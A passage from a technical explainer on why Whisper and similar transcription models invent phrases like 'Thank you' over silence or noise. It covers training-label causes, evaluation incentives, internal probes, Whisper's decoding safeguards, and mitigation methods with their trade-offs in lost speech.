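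Radford and colleagues attribute Whisper's remaining errors, which include transcripts unrelated to the audio, to a combination of weaknesses in encoder-decoder models, language models and the alignment of text with audio. They suspect that further training on high-quality transcripts, or reinforcement learning aimed at decoding performance, would reduce these errors.

### Subtitles as false labels

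Web subtitles often pair non-speech audio with text, although the explanation so far has assumed that such clips have empty transcripts. If a video ends with music while the subtitle reads "Thanks for watching", the last segment pairs music with those words. A model that writes them over music is reproducing an error in its training data.

Unlike a low base rate, false labels can cause errors even when the model gives speech a probability of zero. In another made-up example, the training data has 1,000 segments of music, of which 900 have an empty transcript and 100 have a credit that begins with "Thank". A calibrated model gives the end token a probability of 90 percent over such music, so the transcript is empty. If the developer keeps only one in ten of the empty segments, 90 remain alongside the 100 with the credit. "Thank" then has a probability of 53 percent, and the model writes it.

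Something like this may have happened to Whisper, depending on how Radford and colleagues chose which segments to leave out. They probably went by the transcript. If so, segments with no speech but a false credit in the transcript would have counted as speech and stayed in, and sub-sampling would have raised the proportion of false labels among the segments that actually had no speech.

Their filters probably didn't catch many credits either. They removed transcripts that looked machine-generated, such as those entirely in capitals or without any commas, but "Thanks for watching!" typed by a person usually wouldn't look machine-generated. They also removed near-duplicate transcripts, but that would do little about one closing line shared by thousands of otherwise different videos. When they inspected the sources with high error rates, they found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned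 with the audio.

The best evidence that Whisper learned to write things nobody had said is that early versions tended to guess the speaker's name. The guesses were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues traced this to training transcripts that included the speaker's name, which a model can rarely infer from 30 seconds of audio. They removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without such names. Subtitle credits pose the same kind of problem, because the audio doesn't determine their text either.

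Frieske and Shi deliberately added 10,000 recordings labeled with the wrong sentences to training data that had 104,014 correctly labeled ones. In one version, the wrong sentences came from a small set, so many different recordings shared the same sentence, much as many videos share a credit. The model trained on that data had a word error rate of 16.78 percent on clear speech, compared with 7.27 percent for the ordinary model. It hallucinated on about 8 percent of its test data, and most of its errors were copies of the repeated sentences.

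In another version, every wrong sentence was different. That model seldom copied its training data, but it invented new text more often when a burst of noise came before the speech. So false labels may not only teach the model particular phrases but also weaken the link between audio and text in general. All the test recordings contained speech, however, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about silence.

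Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many subtitle credits Whisper learned from, because the company released the models but not the training data. Subtitles are the likely source of some outputs, such as "subtitles by the Amara.org community". They are a much weaker explanation for "so", "the" and "oh", and "so" was the most common output in one test on city sounds. Those words look more like the openings of ordinary sentences, which a model trained to expect speech would write.

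### Varying the share of non-speech in training

Borodin and colleagues tested the base-rate argument by changing the share of non-speech in the training data. They started from six released Whisper models and froze everything except the end token's row, the weights from which the model computes that token's logit. Across 126 training runs, they trained this row on mixtures with seven different shares of non-speech, from 10 to 90 percent.

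The margin at the first step, measured after each run, is the end token's logit minus the highest logit of any other text token. If the margin is positive, greedy decoding returns an empty transcript. The formula for log-odds predicts that the margin will rise by one for each unit increase in the log-odds of non-speech in the training data.

In all six models, the end token's log-probability margin over the best word rose with the log-odds of non-speech. The slope ranged from 0.80 for Whisper base to 1.89 for large-v3-turbo, and the combined slope was 1.29, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 1.65. Going from 10 to 90 percent non-speech raises the log-odds by 4.4. At the combined slope, this raises the margin by 5.7, which increases the end token's probability relative to the best word about 290-fold.

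This is good evidence that how readily a model abstains depends on how often it saw empty transcripts, because the researchers set the shares themselves. It doesn't confirm the exact formula. The interval for the slope includes 1, but the models differed by more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not show that the slope was close enough to 1 to count as equivalent.

The experiment by Borodin and colleagues also doesn't prove that rare empty transcripts caused the behaviour of the released models. They acknowledge this, since they don't know what share of those models' training transcripts were empty. They adjusted one row of weights in a finished model, whereas OpenAI trained all the weights from scratch. The lowest share they tested, 10 percent, may be far above Whisper's. Their training clips came from a few collections of noise, artificial silence and audiobook speech,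 so the slope might be different for other audio.

An earlier, smaller set of runs with Whisper small gives another reason for caution. After retraining, the margin was 12.7 with 20 percent non-speech and 16.1 with 80 percent, so the end token was strongly favored even at the lower share. In the unmodified model, the margin averages −7.8 at the first step on audio for which it invents text. Reducing the share from 80 to 20 percent lowered the margin by only about 3 points, while the retrained models differ from the original by some 20 points.

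If the slope stayed at about 1, the share would have to fall far below one clip in a million to close that gap. This is only a rough check, because the relationship probably isn't linear over that range and the two margins may come from different clips. But it suggests that a share of around 1 percent wouldn't be low enough to produce Whisper's behaviour on its own. That behaviour fits better with empty transcripts almost never following a language token in training, or with false labels pushing the model toward text.

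A more direct test would be to train the same transcriber from scratch several times, changing only the number of empty clips, and repeat this with and without subtitle credits in the training data. Nobody seems to have published this for a model of Whisper's size.

### Why other transcribers write less

CTC models and transducers also learn mainly from clips with transcripts, so at first sight the base-rate argument should apply to them just as much. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 models on the same tests, and these six show how different the results were:

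| Model | Type | WER on clear read speech | Non-speech clips with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | encoder-decoder | 3.44% | 96.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 2.02% | 77.0% |
| Canary-1B | encoder-decoder | 1.44% | 77.5% |
| HuBERT-large | CTC | 1.97% | 61.4% |
| Conformer-CTC | CTC | 2.08% | 11.1% |
| Conformer-RNN-T | transducer | 1.65% | 1.9% |

A likely reason is that CTC models and transducers learn their base rates from slices of audio rather than whole clips. Blanks are common even during speech, so a single spoken sentence contains many examples of a slice with nothing to write. An encoder-decoder model gets an example of writing nothing only from a clip with nothing to transcribe. If so, the base-rate argument still holds, but the relevant rate is how often each model's symbol for "nothing" appears in training.

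The comparison is inconclusive because the models also differ in training data and size. HuBERT-large produced text for most clips even though it can output blanks. But on non-speech, CTC models and transducers usually produced a short fragment rather than a fluent sentence.

### What word error rate rewards

In the table, Whisper large-v3 and Conformer-CTC are almost equally accurate on read speech, but Whisper writes text for 77 percent of non-speech clips and Conformer-CTC for 11 percent. A developer who compared them only by WER would have no reason to prefer Conformer-CTC.

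WER is undefined for clips without speech, so its test sets consist of speech. The English average on the Open ASR Leaderboard, as Cohere reported it in March 2026, covers eight test sets: one of meetings, two of earnings calls, one of podcasts and YouTube audio, two of audiobooks, one of TED talks and one of speeches in the European Parliament. The leaderboard's other measure is speed, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims. Srivastav and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, observe that WER alone is not enough.

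On a test made up of speech, an empty transcript never scores better than a guess with no more words than the speaker said. If the speaker says *N* words, an empty transcript has *N* deletions. A guess of up to *N* words has at most *N* errors, because each wrong word replaces one that would otherwise count as deleted. A longer guess can have more. For an unintelligible five-word sentence, "thank you" scores the same as an empty transcript if both words are wrong and better if either matches.

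Long recordings are a partial exception. Their transcripts contain words, so WER is defined, and any text a model invents during a pause counts as insertions. When Radford and colleagues added their rule for skipping silent windows, Whisper's average WER on seven sets of long recordings fell from 10.6 to 10.2 percent. This gives developers some reason to suppress invented text, but the gain is small, and WER combines invented text with every other kind of error.

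Test designers could make words written over non-speech count for more by scoring speech and non-speech together. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute has 9,000 words. If they added an hour of non-speech in ten-second clips, and a model wrote "thank you" for 40 percent of them, those 288 extra words would raise its word error rate by 3.2 percentage points. That is more than the 2.0-point gap between Cohere's model and Whisper large-v3 on the leaderboard.

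Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks give language models a similar incentive to guess. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

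The comparison with transcribers holds only partly. A question in a language benchmark has a correct answer, and a model that abstains gets no credit. When a clip contains no speech, the empty transcript is the correct answer, but speech benchmarks don't test for it. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of pretraining errors also applies less well to transcribers. It works best for facts without a pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out from the question. By contrast, whether anyone is speaking is usually audible in the clip.

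There is also more evidence that evaluation misses the problem than that it causes it. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to minimise cross-entropy, not word error rate. Benchmarks could still influence which models and settings developers release, but none of the experiments here measures this.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90 percent sure. They want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while the better-known scores still rewarded guessing. The equivalent for speech-to-text models would be to include non-speech clips in the main leaderboard score and count every invented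 word against the model.

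## What happens inside the model when nobody speaks

When Whisper writes "Thank you" over the hum of a fan, it may be misclassifying the hum as speech, or its internal state may already differ from its state during speech and the decoder writes words anyway. If the second explanation is right, a developer could use that difference to detect when nobody is speaking, instead of training the model to tell fans from voices. Measurements on Whisper favour the second explanation, but they come from a narrow set of recordings.

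### A probe for speech

Borodin and colleagues tested six sizes of Whisper on 630 non-speech clips and 430 speech clips. At each layer, the decoder computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the first text position, before the model had written any words. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a weighted sum of these numbers whether the clip contained speech. They trained the probe on four fifths of the clips and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every clip once.

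They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s* is the probe's score for "no speech", this is the probability that a random non-speech clip gets a higher score than a random speech clip:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{non-speech}}>s_{\text{speech}})$$

A score unrelated to speech gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every non-speech clip above every speech clip gets 1.

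Before the first decoder block (a group of layers), the probe did no better than chance, as expected, because the state at that point depends only on the preliminary tokens and not on the audio. From the first block on, AUROC reached 1.00 in all six models. It fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels, and the original result held when they reduced each state to 50 numbers, so it is unlikely to come from fitting too many numbers to too few clips.

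The probe could have separated the clips by their source, so this result doesn't show that Whisper has a general representation of silence. All the speech clips came from FLEURS, a collection of read sentences, and the researchers had set them to the same loudness. The non-speech clips came from other collections or were generated by computer. Clips from every source appeared in both the training and the test parts, so the probe could have relied on any trait that FLEURS recordings share. Recognising MUSAN, one of the non-speech collections, would not have been enough, because the researchers had mixed MUSAN noise into 120 of the speech clips. A stricter test would train the probe on some collections and test it on others.

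Aparin and colleagues ran that kind of test for a different question, training probes on the state of Whisper's encoder to predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's filter for silent windows. For Whisper small, a probe trained on MUSAN noise had an average AUROC of 0.75 on other MUSAN clips but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the background noise recordings in WHAM!. When the training data included three collections, one of them WHAM!, the AUROC on WHAM! rose to 0.75. Telling speech from non-speech is probably easier than predicting which clips get past the filter, but the drop from 0.75 to 0.46 shows how much a probe can depend on the recordings used to train it.

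### A higher end-token score that still loses

Even a perfect probe would show only that the hidden state contains the information. The transcript depends on the scores the decoder computes from that state, so Borodin and colleagues measured those too. The two AUROC columns in the table show how well the end token's score and the no-speech token's score at the first text position separate the clips. The last column gives the end token's average margin over the highest-scoring word at that position, for clips where the model invented text.

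| Whisper model | AUROC, end token | AUROC, no-speech token | Non-speech clips with text | Margin at first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.977 | 0.953 | 94.9% | −6.4 |
| base | 0.840 | 0.963 | 99.7% | −6.2 |
| small | 0.835 | 0.878 | 96.2% | −7.8 |
| medium | 0.728 | 0.915 | 86.8% | −8.0 |
| large-v3-turbo | 0.995 | 0.988 | 74.3% | −4.6 |
| large-v3 | 0.999 | 0.814 | 77.0% | −4.9 |

In every model, the end token tends to score higher on non-speech than on speech. In large-v3, this score separates the two kinds of clip almost perfectly as measured by AUROC, yet the model writes words for 77 percent of the non-speech clips. Both results are possible because AUROC compares the end token's score across clips, while greedy decoding compares it with the scores of words on the same clip. Suppose the end token's logit is 6 and 5 on two non-speech clips and 1 and 0 on two speech clips,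 and the best word's logit is 10 on all four. The AUROC is then 1, but the decoder writes text for all four clips.

The end token is also much less probable than the best word. A margin of −4.9 means the best word is about 130 times as probable as the end token, and a margin of −8.0 means about 3,000 times. The size of the gap is more informative than its negative sign, because the researchers averaged only over clips where a word was more probable than the end token.

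For Whisper small, the researchers also looked for a cut-off on the margin that would reject at most 10 percent of the speech clips. The best one still left text on 89.8 percent of the non-speech clips. Under the same limit, the no-speech probability, read in the language position as Whisper's software does, left text on only 4.3 percent. So Whisper small outputs a usable signal, though the researchers chose these cut-offs on the same clips they report, which probably makes both results look better than they would on new clips. The 89.8 percent is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Adding a constant to the end token's score should amount to moving the cut-off at the first step, but it left text on only 24.3 percent of the non-speech clips and removed all text from 7.4 percent of the speech clips.

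The end token and the no-speech token seem to depend on different features of the hidden state. Moving the end token's weights toward those of the no-speech token did not stop the invented text in any of the six models.

Borodin and colleagues found the same pattern in two encoder-decoder transcribers unrelated to Whisper. On a smaller set of clips, the end token's margin had an AUROC of 1.000 in Canary-1B and 0.998 in OWSM v3.1, but Canary-1B wrote text for 79.3 percent of the non-speech clips and OWSM v3.1 for 90.7 percent.

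A decoder might also favour an empty transcript in its middle layers and then lose that preference near the end. To check, the researchers applied each model's output layer to the hidden states at earlier depths, a method called the logit lens. In Canary-1B and OWSM, the end token was behind on average at every depth. In MarianMT, a translation model given meaningless text such as a row of punctuation marks, the end token was ahead on average through the middle layers, but the last block reversed this. So encoder-decoder models probably don't all fail in the same way internally.

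### From the first word to a loop

Whisper's software blocks some tokens before the decoder picks its first word. By default, these include opening brackets, asterisks, musical notes and similar symbols, which often introduce a speaker's name or a sound label in subtitles. According to a comment in the code that OpenAI (2022) released with Whisper, this is meant to prevent text that nobody spoke. But over music, a label like "[music]" would be correct and easy for a developer to delete. If the blocked bracket has the highest score, the decoder takes the next best token, which may be an ordinary word. This could be one source of unbracketed labels such as "meow", although that is a guess from the code, not a measured effect.

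When someone speaks, the model chooses each word based on both the audio and the text so far. If someone says "Thank heavens", the sound of "heavens" makes the model less likely to write "you" after "Thank". A fan's hum favours neither word, so the choice depends mostly on which words usually follow "Thank". In its description of Whisper, OpenAI hypothesises that the models hallucinate because they combine predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. The invented sentence is fluent because each word fits the ones before it, so fluency is not evidence that anyone spoke.

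The end token can become the most likely choice at a later step, once the phrase sounds complete. Borodin and colleagues fed each model its own invented transcripts and measured the end token's margin at different positions. Between the first position and position 10, it rose from −6.2 to −1.0 in Whisper base and from −4.9 to 0.3 in large-v3. Both models are therefore much closer to ending the text after some words than before any. But in large-v3 the margin fell to −8.0 at position 30. Only long transcripts reach that position, so this average covers a different and probably stranger set of outputs, in which the model strongly favours continuing.

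Some of these long outputs may be loops. During speech, the sound changes as the speaker moves on, and the decoder can use those changes to track which words it has already transcribed. A steady hum has no such changes. If the text so far contains "thank you thank you", another "thank" is a natural continuation, and each repetition makes the pattern stronger. Radford and colleagues found that loops are more common with greedy decoding, so their procedure for long recordings uses beam search with five candidates. They still list repeat loops among the remaining errors.

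### Text carried into the next window

In a long recording, the text Whisper writes for earlier 30-second windows can influence what it writes for later ones. During training, Radford and colleagues sometimes gave the decoder the transcript that preceded a segment, hoping it would learn to use this context when the audio was ambiguous. In use, the software gives the decoder the text it has already written when it starts each new window. This can help Whisper recognise a name that came up a minute earlier. On seven sets of long recordings, using the earlier text lowered the average WER from 10.2 to 10.0 percent, but on clips from a late-night television show it raised the WER from 4.61 to 6.16 percent.

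If the next window contains no speech, the earlier text may be the strongest clue the decoder has. One user reported a possible example on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Dialog before long pause gets repeated over and over again by Whisper*. The user said "This is a test" once, paused for about two minutes, and then said "lorem ipsum". The transcript consisted of "This is a test." nine times, without "lorem ipsum". Carried-over text is a likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the user called OpenAI's hosted service, whose internal settings are not public.

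OpenAI's released code makes such a chain possible. When the software skips a window as silent, it adds no text but keeps the earlier text, so a sentence from before a long pause is still in the decoder's context afterwards. An invented phrase enters the context the same way as a real one. The software discards the earlier text only after a window it had to decode at a temperature above 0.5.

Carrying text over is still the default in a later version of the software, according to the settings listed on Mintlify, a documentation platform. Cloudflare, which runs Whisper large-v3-turbo as a service, also carries text over by default, but notes that switching this off may help prevent "hallucination loops". A voice agent that transcribes each turn as a separate short recording avoids the problem, unless it supplies earlier text itself.

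### Whisper's safeguards

Whisper's software checks each window's text and can retry or discard it. The paper by Radford and colleagues and OpenAI's code give the same default values:

| Safeguard | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability threshold | −1 | Retry if the average is lower |
| Compression ratio threshold | 2.4 | Retry if the ratio is higher |
| Temperature fallback | 0, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 | Sets the temperature of each attempt |
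| No-speech threshold | 0.6 | Skip the window if the no-speech probability is higher and the mean log-probability is below −1 |

A mean log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37 percent, so this threshold catches text that the decoder gave a low probability.

The compression ratio is used to detect loops. It is the length of the text divided by its length after compression with the zlib library, which stores repetitions in very little space. A single "Thank you." has a ratio of about 0.6, because compression overhead makes it longer than the original. Four copies in a row have a ratio of about 2.0, and five have about 2.6. The check therefore flags the text only at the fifth "Thank you." and can never detect a single one.

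The check also runs on each window separately. Nine copies of "This is a test." in a single window would have a ratio of about 5.7, far above the limit. Spread over two minutes of silence, they come to about two per window, with a ratio of about 1.3. The loop in the forum post may have passed this way, if the hosted service used the same check.

If the text fails either check, the software transcribes the window again at a higher temperature. It divides every logit *z* by the temperature *T* before computing probabilities:

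$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The decoder then draws a token at random from these probabilities. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, it is about 22,000 times as likely at a temperature of 0.2 but only 7 times as likely at 1.0. At a temperature of zero, the decoder always takes the top token or uses beam search. Higher temperatures make the decoder more likely to leave a loop, but also more likely to pick a wrong word. In a reply quoted in the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR*, Whisper's creators acknowledged that the text is "less likely to be correct" after the retries. Even if the attempt at 1.0 also fails, the software keeps its text unless the no-speech rule removes it.

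These checks were not very effective in the tests by Radford and colleagues. Adding temperature fallback to beam search changed none of their seven WER results for long recordings. Those recordings are mostly speech, so the results provide little evidence of how well fallback works on silence. OpenAI writes in its description of Whisper that beam search and temperature changes only somewhat reduce repetition.

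### How a confident phrase overrides the no-speech probability

The no-speech rule is the only safeguard in the table that can leave a window without text, and it does so only when the no-speech probability is high and the log-probability is low. According to a comment in OpenAI's code, the software should not skip a window if the log-probability is high enough, whatever the no-speech probability. This protects real speech when the no-speech probability is wrong.

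The exception fails on silence because invented text can have about the same average log-probability as real speech. In OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a guide to its hosted service, the sample output for the spoken sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day." averages −0.29. The earlier made-up example of "Thank you." averages −0.32, so no threshold could reliably separate the two.

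The average also hides the step that matters most. Suppose a window is silent, the no-speech probability is 0.95, and thousands of openings share the probability so thinly that "Thanks" wins with only 2 percent. The decoder then writes "for", "watching", an exclamation mark and the end token, each with a probability of 90 percent. The mean log-probability is

$$\frac{\log 0.02+4\log 0.9}{5}\approx-0.87$$

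This average is above −1, so the software keeps the phrase. If the decoder had written "So" with a probability of 10 percent and then the end token with 50 percent, the average would be −1.50 and the software would skip the window. The longer phrase had a far less probable opening, but the predictable words after it raised the average. The filter is therefore least likely to catch stock phrases, which Whisper invents most often.

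Aparin and colleagues observe that the no-speech probability is often unexpectedly low when Whisper hallucinates. Removing the second condition would not fix those cases, because the filter would still keep the text.

In the first released version, retries could also override the no-speech rule. A silent window whose text had an average log-probability of −1.50 failed the log-probability check, so the software tried again, up to five times. If a retry produced a phrase with an average above −1, the software accepted it and no longer treated the window as silent. OpenAI's later change, *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, stopped the retries whenever the no-speech probability was above the threshold.

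That change introduced another error. A loop can have a high mean log-probability because each repetition is easy to predict. When the no-speech probability was also high, the software no longer retried the loop, but the high mean log-probability kept the software from skipping the window, so the loop stayed in the transcript. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this by counting a window as silent only if its text also fails the log-probability check. The software now retries these loops, but a single "Thank you." with a high mean log-probability still passes every check.

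### Speech with noise or silence added

Barański and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on speech recordings to which they had added non-speech audio. They detected hallucinations in 0.3 percent of cases with one second added and in 44.5 percent with 30 seconds added. The speech was the same kind of material throughout, so transcribing it well evidently doesn't stop the model from inventing text for the rest of the recording.

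The window length probably contributes to this increase. With one extra second, the window still contains mostly speech, and the decoder can transcribe it and stop. Adding 30 seconds makes the recording longer than one window, so Whisper processes at least one window with little or no speech. There, the decoder must again either produce an empty transcript or output a first word, possibly with the earlier sentence as context. The figures for one and 30 seconds alone don't show whether the rate jumps at the window boundary or climbs steadily.

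Wider beam search made the hallucinations more frequent, although Radford and colleagues had adopted it to reduce loops and found that it lowered WER on long recordings from 11.0 to 10.6 percent. Beam search looks for text with a high overall probability, and over non-speech that can be a stock phrase. By default, OpenAI's software also divides a candidate's log-probability by its length, which favours phrases with a predictable ending, for the same reason that "Thanks for watching!" passes the filter. A wider search might therefore produce a fluent phrase that passes the filter instead of a clumsy one that would not. This explanation is an inference from how the software works.

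Barański and colleagues also tried a silence threshold, which helped only a little. A developer who widens the beam to improve accuracy on speech may get more invented text during pauses, and adjusting the silence threshold is unlikely to offset the increase.

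## Making the model abstain, and the speech this loses

Whisper's internal state differs between speech and non-speech, so several groups have tried to modify the model to use that difference and return nothing when nobody speaks. The risk is a false silence, an empty transcript for audio that contains speech. For example, a voice agent carries on if the user says "stop" and the transcript is empty.

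### When to abstain

Suppose a transcriber can either write text for a clip or return an empty transcript. Text over non-speech does an amount of harm *F*, and an empty transcript for real speech does an amount *D*. The other two outcomes are correct and do no harm. If *P* is the probability that nobody spoke, writing text has an expected harm of *PF* and abstaining has an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*D*. Abstaining is better when *PF* is larger, which means

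$$P>\frac{D}{F+D}$$

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the general rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises it as abstaining when the expected harm of answering exceeds the harm of abstaining. For a speech-to-text model, the harm of abstaining depends on the audio, because an empty transcript is correct if nobody spoke.

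If losing speech is four times as bad as inventing text, then *D* = 4*F* and the threshold is 0.8. At a *P* of 0.7, the expected harm is 0.7*F* from writing text and 1.2*F* from abstaining, so the model should write text even though the clip probably contains no speech. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The rule needs an accurate probability, and nobody has shown that Whisper provides one. Developers instead adjust a setting until the errors they measure look acceptable. This only moves the threshold, so the model invents less text but treats more speech as silence, or the reverse. A better method would make speech and non-speech easier to tell apart, which could reduce both errors. Either change can reduce invented text, and most published results don't show which one occurred.

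### Calm-Whisper

Each layer of Whisper large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, which draw on the text written so far. Wang and colleagues switched off these heads one head number at a time and reran the model on the city sounds in UrbanSound8K.

Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the hallucination rate from 99.97 to 24.10 percent, but raised the WER on clean audiobook speech from 2.12 to 3.57 percent. Masking head 0 as well made both worse, with a rate of 28.91 percent and a WER of 15.87 percent. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than masking head 1 alone. The effects of the heads aren't additive, so the claim that three heads "account for over 75%" of the hallucinations doesn't show how much each one causes. The paper also calls 12 heads robust because the rate rose without them, but the rate started at 99.97 percent, so it could rise by at most two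 or three clips.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the three heads instead of removing them, and froze the rest of the model. They used 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes, the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K was 15.51 percent, and the number of outputs longer than five tokens had fallen from 742 to 91. The WER rose from 2.12 to 2.19 percent on clean audiobook speech and from 4.07 to 4.13 percent on a harder set.

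Retraining the whole decoder on the same data for three passes cut the hallucination rate to 0.01 percent but raised the WER to 100 percent on both speech sets, the same WER as a model that returns nothing. The training data contained no speech, so only the frozen weights kept Calm-Whisper from the same result. The amount of training works much like a threshold. With only the three heads retrained, the model still produced text on 69.79 percent of the clips after three passes and 15.51 percent after five. The WER began to climb faster after five or six passes.

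The small rise in WER suggests that Calm-Whisper rarely returns nothing for clearly read audiobooks, but Wang and colleagues give no false-silence rate and no results for noisy or accented speech. They also chose the heads and the number of passes using the same clips that produced the final result, so that result would probably be weaker on new audio.

The heads may also be specific to Whisper. Borodin and colleagues screened every decoder head in two unrelated encoder-decoder models and masked the eight most promising in each. The share of non-speech clips for which the model wrote text fell from 77.5 to 72.9 percent in Canary-1B and stayed at 100 percent in OWSM v3.1.

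### Steering features and removing directions

Other methods leave the weights alone and change the model's internal values while it runs. Aparin and colleagues do this in the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the encoder's vectors as a much longer list of features, only 50 of which are active at a time. They use a linear classifier to find the features that best predict whether a non-speech clip will get past Whisper's own filter. For large-v3, they then shift the ten strongest of these features in the opposite direction and convert the result back into an ordinary vector.

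*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* works on the decoder. It compares hidden states from non-speech clips that produced text with states from non-speech clips that didn't, and finds the few directions in which they differ most. These directions make up the "hallucination space". During transcription, the method removes the part of the hidden state *h* that lies along them:

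$$h'=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of *B* are the directions to remove (four for large-v3), and α sets how much of each to remove. For example, if α is 1, removing the direction (0, 1) from the state (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). Removing the directions raises Whisper's no-speech probability on non-speech, so its filter rejects more clips. A gated version removes them only if the no-speech probability was already at least 0.05.

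All the results below are for large-v3. The hallucination rates are for UrbanSound8K, and the other columns are for clean audiobook speech.

| Source | Method | Hallucination rate | WER | False silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three heads masked | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | not given |
| Wang and colleagues | Three heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | not given |
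| Aparin and colleagues | Features steered in one layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% | not given |
| Aparin and colleagues | Features steered in two layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | not given |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* | Projection, gated | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 0.04% → 2.86% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* | Projection, always on | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 0.04% → 10.50% |

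The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers count hallucinations differently and the WER before any change is about twice as high in the projection paper as in the other two. Only the changes within a row are very informative. With the projection always on, the WER rises by 8.9 points and false silences by 10.5 points, so most of the extra errors probably come from speech clips the model left blank, not from misheard words.

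Steering two layers raised the share of wrong characters on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin speech, from 10.54 to 66.24 percent. Tests on English speech don't detect this damage. Aparin and colleagues think the errors increased partly because they hadn't trained the autoencoder on Chinese speech. Their hallucination rate also depends on Whisper's filter, so it could drop even if the decoder still writes words.

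Aparin and colleagues reported that steering Whisper small cut the share of non-speech clips with text from 72.63 to 14.11 percent, while the WER on clean speech rose from 3.50 to 4.45 percent. Borodin and colleagues tried the recipe on the same model, using the autoencoder Aparin's group had released, and counted a clip as having text if any letters remained. At the recommended strength, the share fell only from 96.2 to 94.6 percent. It reached zero only at a strength where the WER was 100 percent. These results suggest that steering is sensitive to the choice of features, strength and counting rule. Because the two tests differed in all three, the second isn't a straightforward failure to replicate the first.

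*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* varied Whisper medium's no-speech threshold with and without the projection, so we can check part of what the projection adds beyond a change in threshold. The hallucination rates are averages over three collections of non-speech audio, and the false silences are averages over two sets of audiobook speech.

| No-speech threshold | Hallucination rate, unmodified | False silence, unmodified | Hallucination rate, projection | False silence, projection |
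|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.75% | 0.09% | 7.85% | 4.76% |
| 0.6 | 29.49% | 0.14% | 5.09% | 7.03% |
| 0.5 | 20.42% | 0.35% | 3.78% | 9.01% |
| 0.4 | 13.08% | 0.80% | 2.89% | 10.91% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 in the unmodified model removed about 30 points of invented text and added 0.7 points of false silence. The comparison includes no lower thresholds. At 0.2 or 0.1, the unmodified model might match the projection's 7.85 percent with fewer false silences, so the projection could be a more laborious way to get the same effect as lowering the threshold.

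### Raising the end token's score

An even simpler change is to add a constant, called a bias, to the end token's logit. When Borodin and colleagues added a bias of 8 in Canary-1B, the share of the 150 non-speech clips given text fell from 79.3 percent to zero, while the WER on 60 speech clips stayed about the same, going from 7.02 to 6.94 percent.

OWSM v3.1 has no such comfortable setting:

| Bias | Non-speech clips with text | WER |
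|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 8.19% |
| 6 | 58.0% | 8.92% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 9.43% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 12.79% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 20.91% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 89.69% |

A bias of 8 removes most of the invented text and loses a modest amount of speech. Removing the last few percent loses far more, because a higher bias also cuts real sentences short.

A constant treats every clip alike, so Borodin and colleagues also tried two edits whose effect depends on the hidden state. In the first, they retrained the end token's row of weights, 768 numbers in Whisper small, on equal parts read speech and non-speech with empty transcripts. In the second, called a graft, they found a direction that separates non-speech from speech and added a multiple of it to the row. Each non-speech clip sets a minimum for that multiple, at which the end token scores highest, and each speech clip sets a maximum, beyond which the end token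 would cut off a correct word. For Whisper small the permitted range was 0.53 to 10.91, and they used the geometric mean of those limits, 2.4.

After 50 training steps with the retrained row, none of the six Whisper models wrote text for any of 630 non-speech clips. But the retrained row also made Whisper small return nothing for 67.7 percent of the 430 speech clips in the same test collection, which include sped-up, noisy and overlapping voices. The graft returned nothing for 35.6 percent. The audiobook test did not reveal this loss. Whisper small's WER remained at 5.11 percent on audiobook speech kept out of training, presumably because the row had learned from the same kind of speech.

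### A held-out test

The researchers had looked at those clips while developing the methods, so they ran one more test on new ones. They fixed every method and setting in advance, then ran Whisper small on 300 non-speech and 300 speech clips. The new clips shared no recordings or speakers with those used to fit or choose the methods. The speech included clean audiobooks, noisy recordings and accented speakers, but no spontaneous conversation.

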